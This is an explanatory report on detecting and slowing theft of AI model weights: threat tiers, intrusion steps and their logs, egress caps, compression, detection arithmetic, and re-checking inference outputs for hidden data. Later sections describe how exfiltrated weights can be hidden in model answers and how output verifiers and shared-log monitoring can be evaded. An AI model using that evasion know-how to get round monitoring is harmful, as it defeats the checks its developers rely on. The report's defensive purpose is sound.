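# Rapid detection of unauthorised access to AI model weights and training infrastructure

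## What has to be protected, from whom, and what counts as detection

A trained AI model is stored as files of numbers called weights, which training adjusted until the model produced useful output. Anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model without the company that made it. Detecting unauthorised access to weights, and to the machines that produce them, is a branch of computer security that aims to notice intruders early enough to limit the damage. Most of its tools are ordinary, though a few rely on features specific to AI models. The ordinary tools are records of logins, programs, network traffic and file reads, which software and people search for signs of trouble.

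The hardest intruders to detect are state attackers, which are hacking groups that a government runs or directs. Nobody has published figures on how often a frontier AI developer (a company whose models are among the most capable of their time) detects such a group inside its systems. The evidence is indirect and comes from calculations, laboratory tests, staged attacks on other organisations, and investigations of intrusions that were eventually discovered.

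### The weights and their copies

Engineers repeatedly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so that a crashed run can resume and researchers can compare stages. These files are large, and *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. Their size helps defenders, because a terabyte of data is harder to move unnoticed than a training technique that fits in a few lines of code.

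Although weight files are large, they still exist in many copies. RAND considers five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: the training cluster, research on trained models, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. In the public service, the weights are stored on inference servers, which answer users' requests. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strongest protection, lists fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and interpretability research (the study of what a model's internal parts compute) among the jobs that require direct access to the weights.

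RAND also warns about unplanned copies of the weights, including backups, research teams' local copies and forgotten checkpoints. Its parallels come from other industries, such as the theft of Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment than the live one. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data centres. These copies matter because a thief can target the least protected one, and a security team can't monitor copies it doesn't know about.

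### Why discovery afterwards is a poor substitute

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and nothing the owner does later affects the copy. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained this in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A thief can run the model where the developer can't monitor its use, as it can with customers, and can train away the model's refusals of dangerous requests. RAND compares a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 with a running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the files.

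Rodriguez and Harris record Nevo's answer to the objection that models age quickly and a stolen one soon loses its value. Nevo says this depends on the threat. In competition between countries, ageing does reduce the model's value, though the theft might still give the thief years of advantage. For misuse, ageing hardly matters, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one appears. A company that discovers a theft late can't undo the loss, but it can close the route before someone steals its next model the same way.

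### Theft, tampering and borrowed access

Theft breaches confidentiality, but an intruder in a training cluster can also attack integrity by altering the data, code or weights. Thiergart argues that covert sabotage whose effects are slight at first could set a developer back badly when competitors are close.

Theft and sabotage call for different detection. A saboteur doesn't need to move large files out, so monitoring outgoing traffic may show very little. The defender has to compare files with trusted versions instead. That works for a finished model, whose weights should never change. It works much less well during training, when the weights change at every step and poisoned data looks like any other data. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of poisoned data an open research problem. RAND's 2024 study doesn't cover integrity, so a company's place on the RAND scale reflects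 only its protection against theft.

A person can also use a model through someone else's account. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. Such access is serious, but the developer can revoke it, leaving the group without the model.

Distillation is a borderline case, in which someone sends a model a very large number of requests and trains another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND reasonably counts distillation among the ways to steal a model, since the result mimics the original. But the evidence is in the logs of customer requests, so a system that only monitors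 access to the weight files would not detect it.

### Attackers and security levels

For its 2024 report RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- abusing existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
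- going around that system, for instance to a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate.

Strong defences against one category of attack don't make up for weak defences against another. The range of categories also makes detection harder, because several leave little evidence in any computer log. For example, a bribed engineer logs in under her own name.

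RAND then sorted attackers into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and matched each with a security level (SL1 to SL5). The table condenses the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Attacker | Rough size of one operation | Who this includes | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
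| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
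| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most | SL5 |

The claims made for the levels get weaker towards the top. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them, and in 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach. The levels also cover many kinds of security, from door guards to encryption. Monitoring is only one part, and it grows from logging at SL2 to hardware-protected logs at SL4. We therefore can't infer from a level such as SL3 how likely a company is to notice a given intruder.

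The specialists largely agreed about the weaker attackers and the lower levels of the scale, but they disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also warned that its assessments might understate the threat. It noted that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Conclusions drawn only from intrusions that came to light therefore rest on cases where the attackers failed to stay hidden.

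Informed outsiders place today's laboratories around SL3, with some spread. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, offered her own guess that most were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She said that nobody states these things publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged the companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3 in 2026. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of December 2026 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes a named source from the same report, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official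 who has studied both companies, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

The agreement among these estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because none comes with a published audit and they may well draw on the same conversations and company documents. The first detailed checklist to audit against, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), appeared only in August 2026. It breaks SL3 into 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors. Still, no estimate puts a whole company at SL4, the lowest level meant to stop ordinary state operations. If that is right, a determined state group has a fair chance of getting in, and much then depends on whether anyone notices.

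### One intrusion, step by step

The attack vectors are single techniques, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a real campaign chains several of them. Suppose a state group wants the latest checkpoint of a model in training. Each step it takes leaves some telemetry, the records that systems keep of their activity.

**Entry.** An engineer types her password into a fake login page and approves the prompt that follows. The group can now log in as her. The login record shows the account, time, network address, device and authentication method, and the address or device may be one she hasn't used before. If the group sent her malicious software instead, the process records on her laptop would show which program started which. A document viewer starting a command shell is a common sign of an attack. Many companies install an endpoint sensor, which is software that keeps such records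 and checks them for suspicious activity. If the group uses a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, the break-in itself may not look suspicious, and the sensor has to detect what the intruder does next.

**Credential theft.** The engineer's account can't read the checkpoints, so the group looks for one that can. RAND gives the example of NotPetya, a destructive program that used the tool mimikatz to pull passwords from computers' memory. Process records can show one program reading another's memory. An access key stored in a configuration file is easier to steal, and the theft may leave no trace beyond a single file read.

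**Lateral movement.** The group uses the new credentials to move from the laptop to an office server and then to a machine inside the cluster. Each hop produces a login record at the destination and a network flow record, which shows which machines connected, when, and how many bytes passed between them. If the group submits a job to the cluster, the job scheduler records that too. Because each login is technically valid, the only sign of the intruder may be an unusual combination of account, machine and time.

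**Reaching the weights.** The group may need to widen its permissions. Cloud control logs record administrative acts such as creating an access key, changing a permission or taking a snapshot of a disk. Storage access logs record which identity read which file, and if the company encrypts its weights, the key management system logs requests to decrypt them. Training jobs and inference servers routinely read entire checkpoints, so a full read is suspicious only when it comes from the wrong identity or at the wrong time.

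**Staging.** The group compresses the files, encrypts them, splits them into pieces and gathers the pieces on a machine that can reach the internet. Process records show the compression program running, storage logs show large writes, and network flows show a surge in internal traffic. A group in a hurry can skip this step and stream the data directly out of the network.

In **exfiltration**, the attacker moves the data out, perhaps within minutes over a fast link. Flow records at the network edge show the volume, duration and destination of each transfer. A patient group may spread the transfer over weeks and many destinations so that no single flow stands out. It may also copy the files from the company's cloud account to one of its own, which leaves a trace only in the cloud and storage logs because nothing crosses the company's network edge. Even isolated networks need monitoring. One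 expert RAND consulted said that automated tests on classified networks, which should have no outside connection, found unintended communication about 300 times a year.

An intruder with administrator rights may remove much of this trail by switching off sensors or deleting logs, and RAND cautions that an attacker with many zero-days can undermine monitoring software generally. An insider can avoid leaving much of the trail in the first place, because he already has a login and perhaps the right to read the files, and so skips the early steps. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo calculated that if 50 people have full read access and each has a 98 per cent chance of not leaking, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. The 98 per cent is his illustration, and the calculation assumes the 50 act independently, but it shows why some specialists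 want to limit access to the low tens of people.

### Alarm, recognition, stopping

Claims about detection usually come as one of three figures, and each is easy to misread.

The detection rate is the share of attacks, or of attack steps, that raise an alarm. These two rates can differ widely. If a sensor reacts to exactly one step in each of ten twenty-step attacks, it has detected 100 per cent of the attacks but 5 per cent of the steps. Neither figure depends on whether the detected step was the first or the last.

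The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. It differs from the share of alarms that are false, which can be very high even when the false-alarm rate is very low. If a company records 100 million harmless events a day and its false-alarm rate is one in 100,000, its analysts have 1,000 false alarms to review each day.

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first entry and the discovery of the intrusion. Investigators can calculate it only for discovered intrusions, so published averages leave out the most successful attackers. A short dwell time doesn't guarantee safety either, because the intruder may reach the weights before being discovered. Ten days is soon enough if the intruder needs twenty days to reach them, but not if he needs only two.

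Three separate events underlie these figures. A system raises an alarm, a person or program recognises that the alarm means an intrusion, and a person or automatic control stops the intruder. For example, at 2:10 on a Tuesday morning an unfamiliar account reads a checkpoint and a sensor raises an alarm. By 2:50 the intruder has taken the files. At 9:00 an analyst mistakes the alarm for a researcher's overnight job and closes it. On Thursday a colleague connects it with an odd login from Monday and realises what happened, and by Friday evening the company has revoked the stolen credentials. A test of the sensor would score this as a detection, and an incident report would give a dwell time of three days, which is very short, even though nobody stopped the theft of the weights.

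A cap on how much data may leave the network in a given time can also stop a transfer before anyone has recognised the intrusion. The intruder is then still inside, undetected, and can look for another way out. An intruder can also keep access after being recognised if the response is incomplete. If the company cancels one stolen password but misses a second, the intruder can use the second to log in again.

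## How fast detection must be, and how many false alarms it can afford: the calculations

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to get them out, and the defender has only that long to catch him in the act. The basic calculation is a division:

copying time = size of the weights ÷ outgoing data rate the intruder can use

A model of one terabyte (TB) is 8 trillion bits. An intruder could copy it out in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a common speed in data centres. If the developer limits outbound traffic to 1,000 gigabytes (GB) a day, the copy takes one day if the intruder uses the whole limit. It takes 200 days if the intruder can use only 0.5 per cent of it, or 5 GB a day.

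The last two figures come from Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, who considered an intruder hiding pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers to users. Their defence re-runs a sample of logged requests on a trusted machine, and in their best test it left such an intruder less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. (The paper prints the daily traffic as 1,000 "Gb", normally gigabits, but the one-day figure only works with gigabytes.)

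Outsiders can only guess at the real traffic and model sizes. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, assumed that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB. He scaled the traffic up from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, but his footnote gives a trillion tokens at two bytes each as 500 GB instead of 2 TB. Correcting this raises his traffic estimate to about 4 TB a day. A commenter on the post used Google's token counts and Elon Musk's statements about the size of the Grok models to estimate daily traffic per data centre and model size at 1 to 10 TB each. Rinberg largely agreed. Across that range, the one-day figure could be anything from 2.4 hours to ten days.

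The result also depends on what the thief wants, because file size protects a large model much better than a small one. Some customers run a public model with a small private add-on that adapts it to their work. Rinberg gives the example of a 100 MB add-on on a network that normally sends out 1 GB a day. At that rate, an intruder could copy the add-on in 2.4 hours.

### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

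Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues divide thefts by speed. A fast theft ends before anyone can intervene. For example, an intruder who controls 10,000 servers could have each one send out one ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives an incident team time to notice and act. A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the time it is complete.

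Human responders can therefore affect intermediate and slow thefts but not fast ones. A 13-minute theft may end before the analyst on duty opens the alarm, so only an automatic control can help. In a slow theft, responders have plenty of time, but the intruder has chosen a rate that leaves them very little to detect. According to Rinberg, limits on outgoing data should turn fast thefts into intermediate ones, and monitoring and response should turn intermediate thefts into slow ones.

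Nevo's distinction between competition and misuse matters here because a 200-day delay hurts a rival company or country more than it hurts someone who wants to misuse the model.

Slow theft through answers also costs money, because the thief has to pay for the answers that carry the data. A commenter on *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, an online discussion of the same research, estimated $1.4 million for a 1 TB model at $25 per million tokens, assuming that every bit of every answer carried stolen data. The commenter counted a terabyte as a terabit, so the correct figure is about $11 million. If only 0.5 per cent of the capacity is usable, the cost is more than $2 billion, far above the reported training cost of GPT-4. A thief who can get answers without paying avoids this cost.

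### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit is a cap on outgoing data. Someone who controls every inference server still can't send out more than the limit allows, however they gained control. The mechanism can also be simple enough to check thoroughly. Rinberg thinks it should need fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a cable of limited capacity.

The cap can't be lower than the legitimate traffic, because customers need their answers. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that this might still be low enough. In the strongest version of his proposal, a model sends out less data over its whole working life than its weights contain, which would make theft over the network impossible. The argument depends on three assumptions.

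The first is that a company's best model generates roughly as many tokens as it has parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Greenblatt reasoned that if a company's model was going to generate far more tokens than it was trained on, the company would do better to spend more on training a better model. Under the scaling rule he used, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of tokens it generates might be similar to its number of parameters. In addition, most of the tokens a model processes are customers' questions, which don't have to be sent back out of the building.

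Greenblatt also assumed that answers compress very well. A weaker model outside the protected area can predict much of what the strong model will write, so only the differences have to cross the boundary. He hoped for 0.1 bits per token but thought this unlikely without further measures. An experiment that Fabien Roger ran for the post got below 1 bit per token.

Finally, he assumed that an intruder can use only a small part of the traffic, because real users would notice if their answers became strange.

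Greenblatt's example is a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in total. At 0.1 bits each, the tokens take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the model. At 1 bit each, which is about what the experiment achieved, they take up 100 TB, the same as the model, so the guarantee disappears. Greenblatt, who said he was no security expert, gave the scheme about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network. He gave about a 60 per cent chance that serious work on compression and limits would be a useful line of defence.

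The modest claim has held up better. Rinberg's commenter estimated that Google's models together were already writing about 100 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, enough for Greenblatt's 8 billion books in eight months. The same commenter put current models at 1 to 10 TB, far below the 100 TB in the example. If a data centre sends out roughly one model's worth of text a day, no plausible compression would make a year of traffic smaller than the weights. An egress limit then delays the theft, which helps only if someone uses the delay to find the intruder.

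How long the cap delays an intruder depends on details that the division leaves out. The cap has to allow for busy hours, so it leaves spare capacity at quiet ones that an intruder could use. Rinberg suggests a rule that permits short bursts but fixes the total for the day. An intruder who took all the traffic, however, would make every customer's request fail, and somebody would notice. If he can take only a tenth without being obvious, a theft that would have taken one day takes ten.

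A cap also protects only the copies behind it, so it doesn't protect a checkpoint on a researcher's laptop or stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Greenblatt adds that an intruder who can't remove the model may run it where it is, for their own purposes and without the usual monitoring. He considers this less bad than theft but still a serious problem.

Anthropic has put a version of the idea into use. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around its model weights, which block suspicious traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make theft before detection very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet. The announcement doesn't give the permitted transfer rate, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how long copying the weights would take.

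### Compression helps both sides

A developer can compress its answers and lower the cap accordingly. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this compression on a large public collection of chatbot conversations. A general language model compressed the answers without loss to 18 per cent of their original size, and versions adapted to particular subjects compressed them to 9 or 10 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the standard tool gzip. Lowering the cap tenfold would extend the one-day theft to ten days. However, the method is fragile, because the compressing and decompressing machines must compute identical predictions, and small numerical differences between them can garble the text.

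They also tried methods that change the text. Asking the model to restate its solution briefly shrank competition maths answers to between 3 and 4 per cent. The most extreme method lets a weak model ask a strong one ten yes-or-no questions, so that only ten bits cross the boundary. This could in principle stretch one day to 250 or more. But on the harder tests, the weak model corrected its answers to only 7 to 38 per cent of the problems it had failed and the strong model had solved. On the easier tests, the weak model did almost as well when it answered its own questions. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production.

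A thief can also compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a thief can accept damage no company would tolerate in a running service, because he can repair the model later with further training. They claim that he can compress the weights 16-fold to 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs", cutting the time a theft takes from months to days.

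Their measurements support the lower end of that claim better than the upper end. They cut a model of 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which is closer to 14-fold than 16-fold. After repair it scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. A model of 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits per parameter, and still lost five points at 3 bits. It had received only a twentieth as much repair training, so this doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. The largest figure, 160-fold for a model of 70 billion parameters, rests only on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, because the researchers didn't run full evaluations of that model. Companies also often serve models at a half or a quarter of their 16-bit size already, so a thief who takes those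 files gains less by compressing them further.

To calculate the theft times, Brown and colleagues assumed a 1.8-trillion-parameter model, an intruder who hides data in answers, and 32-fold compression, which they call extreme. Their inputs most favourable to the attacker give the following times.

| What the service sends to users | Theft time, uncompressed | Theft time, 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
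| Text | about 16 years | about 6 months |
| Text and images | 118 days | under 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | under 5 hours |

With the 14-fold compression tested on the small model, the theft through text and images would take eight or nine days. Adding images to text speeds up the theft even more than compression does, about 50-fold, because image files have much more room to hide data. The paper therefore suggests keeping the machines that hold the main weights separate from those that send out images and sound.

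The researchers also tested three defences. The first, training a model to resist compression, raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 per cent. The second regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An attacker who knows about the rearrangement can largely undo it, although doing so for a whole model at once proved much harder than for a single layer.

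They favoured the third, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where the developer made that copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. The full signature remained readable after further training, but the researchers didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark identifies a stolen copy once the owner can examine that copy's weights, so it doesn't detect a theft in progress. A state that keeps the model on its own computers may never allow that examination.

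### The race between theft and discovery

A longer theft helps the defender only if the defender finds intruders in that time. Suppose that an intruder runs the same risk of discovery every day. His chance of remaining hidden then halves with each median dwell time, D, the time by which defenders have found half of such intruders. If the theft takes T days, the chance of catching him before he finishes is

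P(caught in time) = 1 − 2^(−T/D)

The table uses a median dwell time of 10 days for a quick defender and 400 days for a slow one. Investigators have reported dwell times in both ranges.

| Theft time | Caught in time if D = 10 days | Caught in time if D = 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| 13 minutes | 0.06% | 0.002% |
| 1 day | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| 10 days | 50% | 1.7% |
| 200 days | nearly 100% | 29% |

Only the ratio of T to D matters, so halving the time to discovery helps as much as doubling the time to copy. A developer that normally takes more than a year to detect a state hacking group would probably not discover even a 200-day theft before it was complete.

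Brown and colleagues use the same kind of model, with a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. This gives a median dwell time of about 693 days, longer than for either defender in the table. In their text-and-images case, compression reduces the chance of catching the thief in time from 11 to 0.4 per cent.

The chance of catching an intruder is higher if detection can begin at the break-in. An intruder who needs 30 days to find the weights and one day to copy them is exposed for 31 days. With D at 10 days, the chance of catching him before he finishes is 88 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent if only the copying can be detected. With D at 400 days, it is still only about 5 per cent. Responding also takes time. If a company needs a day to cut off an intruder after discovering him, it can't stop a one-day theft by detecting the copying.

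The formula's weakest assumption is that the chance of detection is the same every day. Sensors have much more to detect when an intruder moves a terabyte than when he is inactive, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores this. A thief who speeds up shortens T but probably also raises his daily risk of detection, so the formula overstates the benefit of moving quickly and may overstate the risk of moving slowly.

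Intruders also differ in skill. Suppose that half are clumsy, with a median dwell time of 2 days, and half are skilled, with a median of 1,000 days. If a theft takes 200 days, the defender would catch only about 56 per cent of the thieves in time, nearly all the clumsy ones and about one in eight of the skilled ones. But the median for the whole group is about two weeks, and putting that number into the formula makes the theft look almost certain to fail. Published medians have the same problem, and they also leave out intruders who were never found. For a state attacker, the relevant D is the one for skilled intruders, which defenders know least about.

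### Most alarms are false

A developer could try to shorten D by making its sensors more sensitive, but that brings more false alarms. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit what a detection system can do, because attacks are very rare compared with harmless activity.

Suppose a company records a million sessions a day, ten of them hostile. Its sensor detects 99 per cent of hostile sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Each day it produces about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of alarms are true. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would add one true alarm every ten days. To make half the alarms true, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000 harmless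 sessions. Axelsson warned in the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), that the necessary false-alarm rate might sometimes be unattainable.

The problem appears even when attacks are much more common. In a lecture example from the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, one connection in a hundred is an attack and the system classifies 90 per cent of connections correctly. About 92 per cent of its alarms are still false.

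If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, 1,000 a day take about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 analysts. With fewer analysts, true alarms wait in a queue while the copying continues. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting before responding. Waiting may be sensible when a theft takes weeks, but it would let a 13-minute theft finish. An automatic shutdown could stop a fast theft, but with this sensor it would also interrupt legitimate work a thousand times a day.

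Egress limits partly avoid the dilemma because a fixed cap applies whether or not a session is hostile. The company can also avoid it by monitoring fewer events. If only 200 sessions a day read a complete checkpoint, the same 0.1 per cent rate produces one false alarm every five days, and the company can investigate each one immediately. A decoy, such as a fake checkpoint that no legitimate user has reason to open, produces even fewer. However, these alarms cover only a few of the intruder's possible actions.

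A company can also learn from its false alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse them as closely as true ones. If the same nightly backup causes 300 of the 1,000 alarms, a narrow exception for that backup removes nearly a third of the work, but it also gives an intruder a reason to imitate the backup.

### When many alarms amount to one

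An intrusion takes many steps, which should give the defender many chances to detect it. If an intruder takes 20 steps and each has a 10 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of no alarm is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12 per cent. The defender therefore gets at least one alarm in 88 per cent of intrusions, even though each sensor is poor on its own.

That result requires the alarms to be independent, so that missing one step doesn't change the chance of detecting the next. If instead all 20 alarms depend on the same endpoint sensor, and 90 per cent of intruders know how to switch it off, the other 10 per cent trigger every alarm and the rest trigger none. Each step still has a 10 per cent chance of raising an alarm, but the overall detection rate falls from 88 per cent to 10 per cent. A test that published only the rate per step would give the same result in both cases.

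State attackers are the most likely to find such a shared blind spot. Sensors from one supplier may share a flaw, and alarms from several suppliers may all pass through one log server. A stolen password can make every later login look legitimate. In the calculation behind the 200-day theft, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the logs, that the intruder can't predict which answers the verifier will check, and that he has no hidden channel such as the timing of messages. If he can alter the logs, all the checks that rely on them fail together.

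Independent errors also help reduce false alarms. In the example of a million sessions, a company might act only when two sensors both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, this reduces the false alarms from 1,000 a day to one and keeps 9.8 of the 10 true ones. But an engineer who works from a hotel at midnight and moves a large file may set off both a login sensor and a network sensor for the same innocent reason. The second sensor helps less as such cases become more common.

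The 88 per cent also overstates the chance of a timely alarm, because an alarm at step 20 may come after the weights have gone. If the copying starts at step 15, only the first 14 steps can give advance warning, and the chance of at least one alarm in those steps is 77 per cent. Somebody must still distinguish that alarm from the false ones and act on it before the copy is complete.

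## Experiments on checking a model's answers for hidden data

A developer can limit the traffic leaving its inference servers but cannot block it all without shutting down the service. An intruder who takes over such a server can therefore hide pieces of the weights in the wording of the model's answers, and an accomplice with a customer account can collect them.

Reading the answers doesn't help much, because text that carries hidden data can look ordinary. Statistical tests have a similar weakness. Rinberg and colleagues, whose defence produced the 200-day theft time, cite a 2002 proof by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn that hidden data can escape any practical test of how natural a text looks, provided standard cryptography works. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with a test that measured how surprising a model's words were on average. The test exposed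 servers running a degraded copy of the model, but it did little better than chance once the researchers adjusted the copy's randomness to bring the average back to normal.

Unlike an outside reader, the developer can find out which random numbers the model should have used to choose each word.

### Re-running the answers

In Rinberg and colleagues' inference verification scheme, a gateway between the inference servers and the internet logs every request and answer, along with the seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. Restarting the generator with the same seed reproduces the same numbers. An isolated machine with trusted copies of the model and its software then re-runs a secret random sample of the logged requests and compares its answers with the logged ones token by token.

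The trusted machine takes the logged answer and calculates, at each position, which token it would have chosen after the words so far. It can do this for all positions in one pass, which is typically at least three times as fast as writing the answer. If the machine wrote a new answer instead, one different word near the start would change everything after it and make the rest of the comparison meaningless.

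The sample has to be secret because an intruder who knew which answers the developer would check could put the data in the others. It can be small. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, about 460 random checks give a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 checks give the same chance of including at least 100. A service that sends out 1 TB a day in messages of 2 KB sends 500 million messages, so even the larger sample is only about 0.0025 per cent of a day's traffic. The developer still has to recognise which of the sampled answers carry hidden data.

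### How the seed determines the words

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Many systems then choose a token by the Gumbel-Max rule. They add a random number to each score and take the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token *i* with the highest value of ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, gᵢ is the random number for that token, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the random numbers affect the choice. The random numbers are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is chosen exactly as often as the model's probabilities require.

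Suppose a sentence begins "The train was", the temperature is 1, and the model's scores are 2.0 for "late", 1.5 for "full" and 0.2 for "early". The seed produces the random numbers 0.3, 1.1 and 0.4. Adding these to the scores gives totals of 2.3, 2.6 and 0.6, so the answer continues with "full", which has the highest total. "Late" would have looked just as natural to a customer, but someone with the seed could tell it was the wrong word because its total is 0.3 lower than that of "full".

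The scores vary slightly from run to run, so the developer can't treat every wrong word as proof of an error or an attack. If the totals for "full" and "late" were 2.600 and 2.599, a difference in the third decimal place could reverse their order, and two machines would choose different words even though neither was faulty or compromised.

The verifier therefore has to judge how likely it is that noise caused a mismatch. For two candidates, the calculation is

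likelihood = Φ(−Δ ÷ (σ√2))

where Δ is the gap between the totals, σ is the typical size of the noise in each score, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a distance into a probability. With σ at 0.1, noise would reverse the gap of 0.001 almost half the time, but would reverse the gap of 0.3 less than 2 per cent of the time. A gap of 1 would practically never reverse. The developer sets a likelihood threshold using traffic it knows to be honest, and any token below the threshold counts as suspect.

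Raising the threshold lets less hidden data through but flags more words that contain no hidden data. How well any threshold can work depends on how noisy the honest machines are.

### How far honest machines disagree

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. The order depends on the graphics processor, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. The effect can be larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. A tiny difference can send the token through different sub-networks, which produce noticeably different scores.

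Karvonen and colleagues measured this noise on three open-weight models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. They ran the models on two types of graphics processor and with different software, collecting about a million tokens for each setup. When the server and the verifier used the same seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates.

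The researchers also tested the check on faults rather than thefts, such as a server using the wrong seed or a model with its weights cut to 4 bits per parameter. The check separated the 4-bit models from correctly configured ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller faults took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because even a faulty server often produced the right token more than 95 per cent of the time, so a single token rarely gave enough evidence to tell whether there was a fault.

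Detection was harder on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, than on the other models. Honest results from two types of processor varied so much that the standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. Detection became reliable again when the server and verifier had the same hardware, or when the score gave more weight to rare large gaps. One widely used software package differed so much from the others on this model that the researchers left it out of their main comparison. A developer must similarly decide how much variation to accept, and each type of machine it accepts as honest adds variation in which an intruder can hide data.

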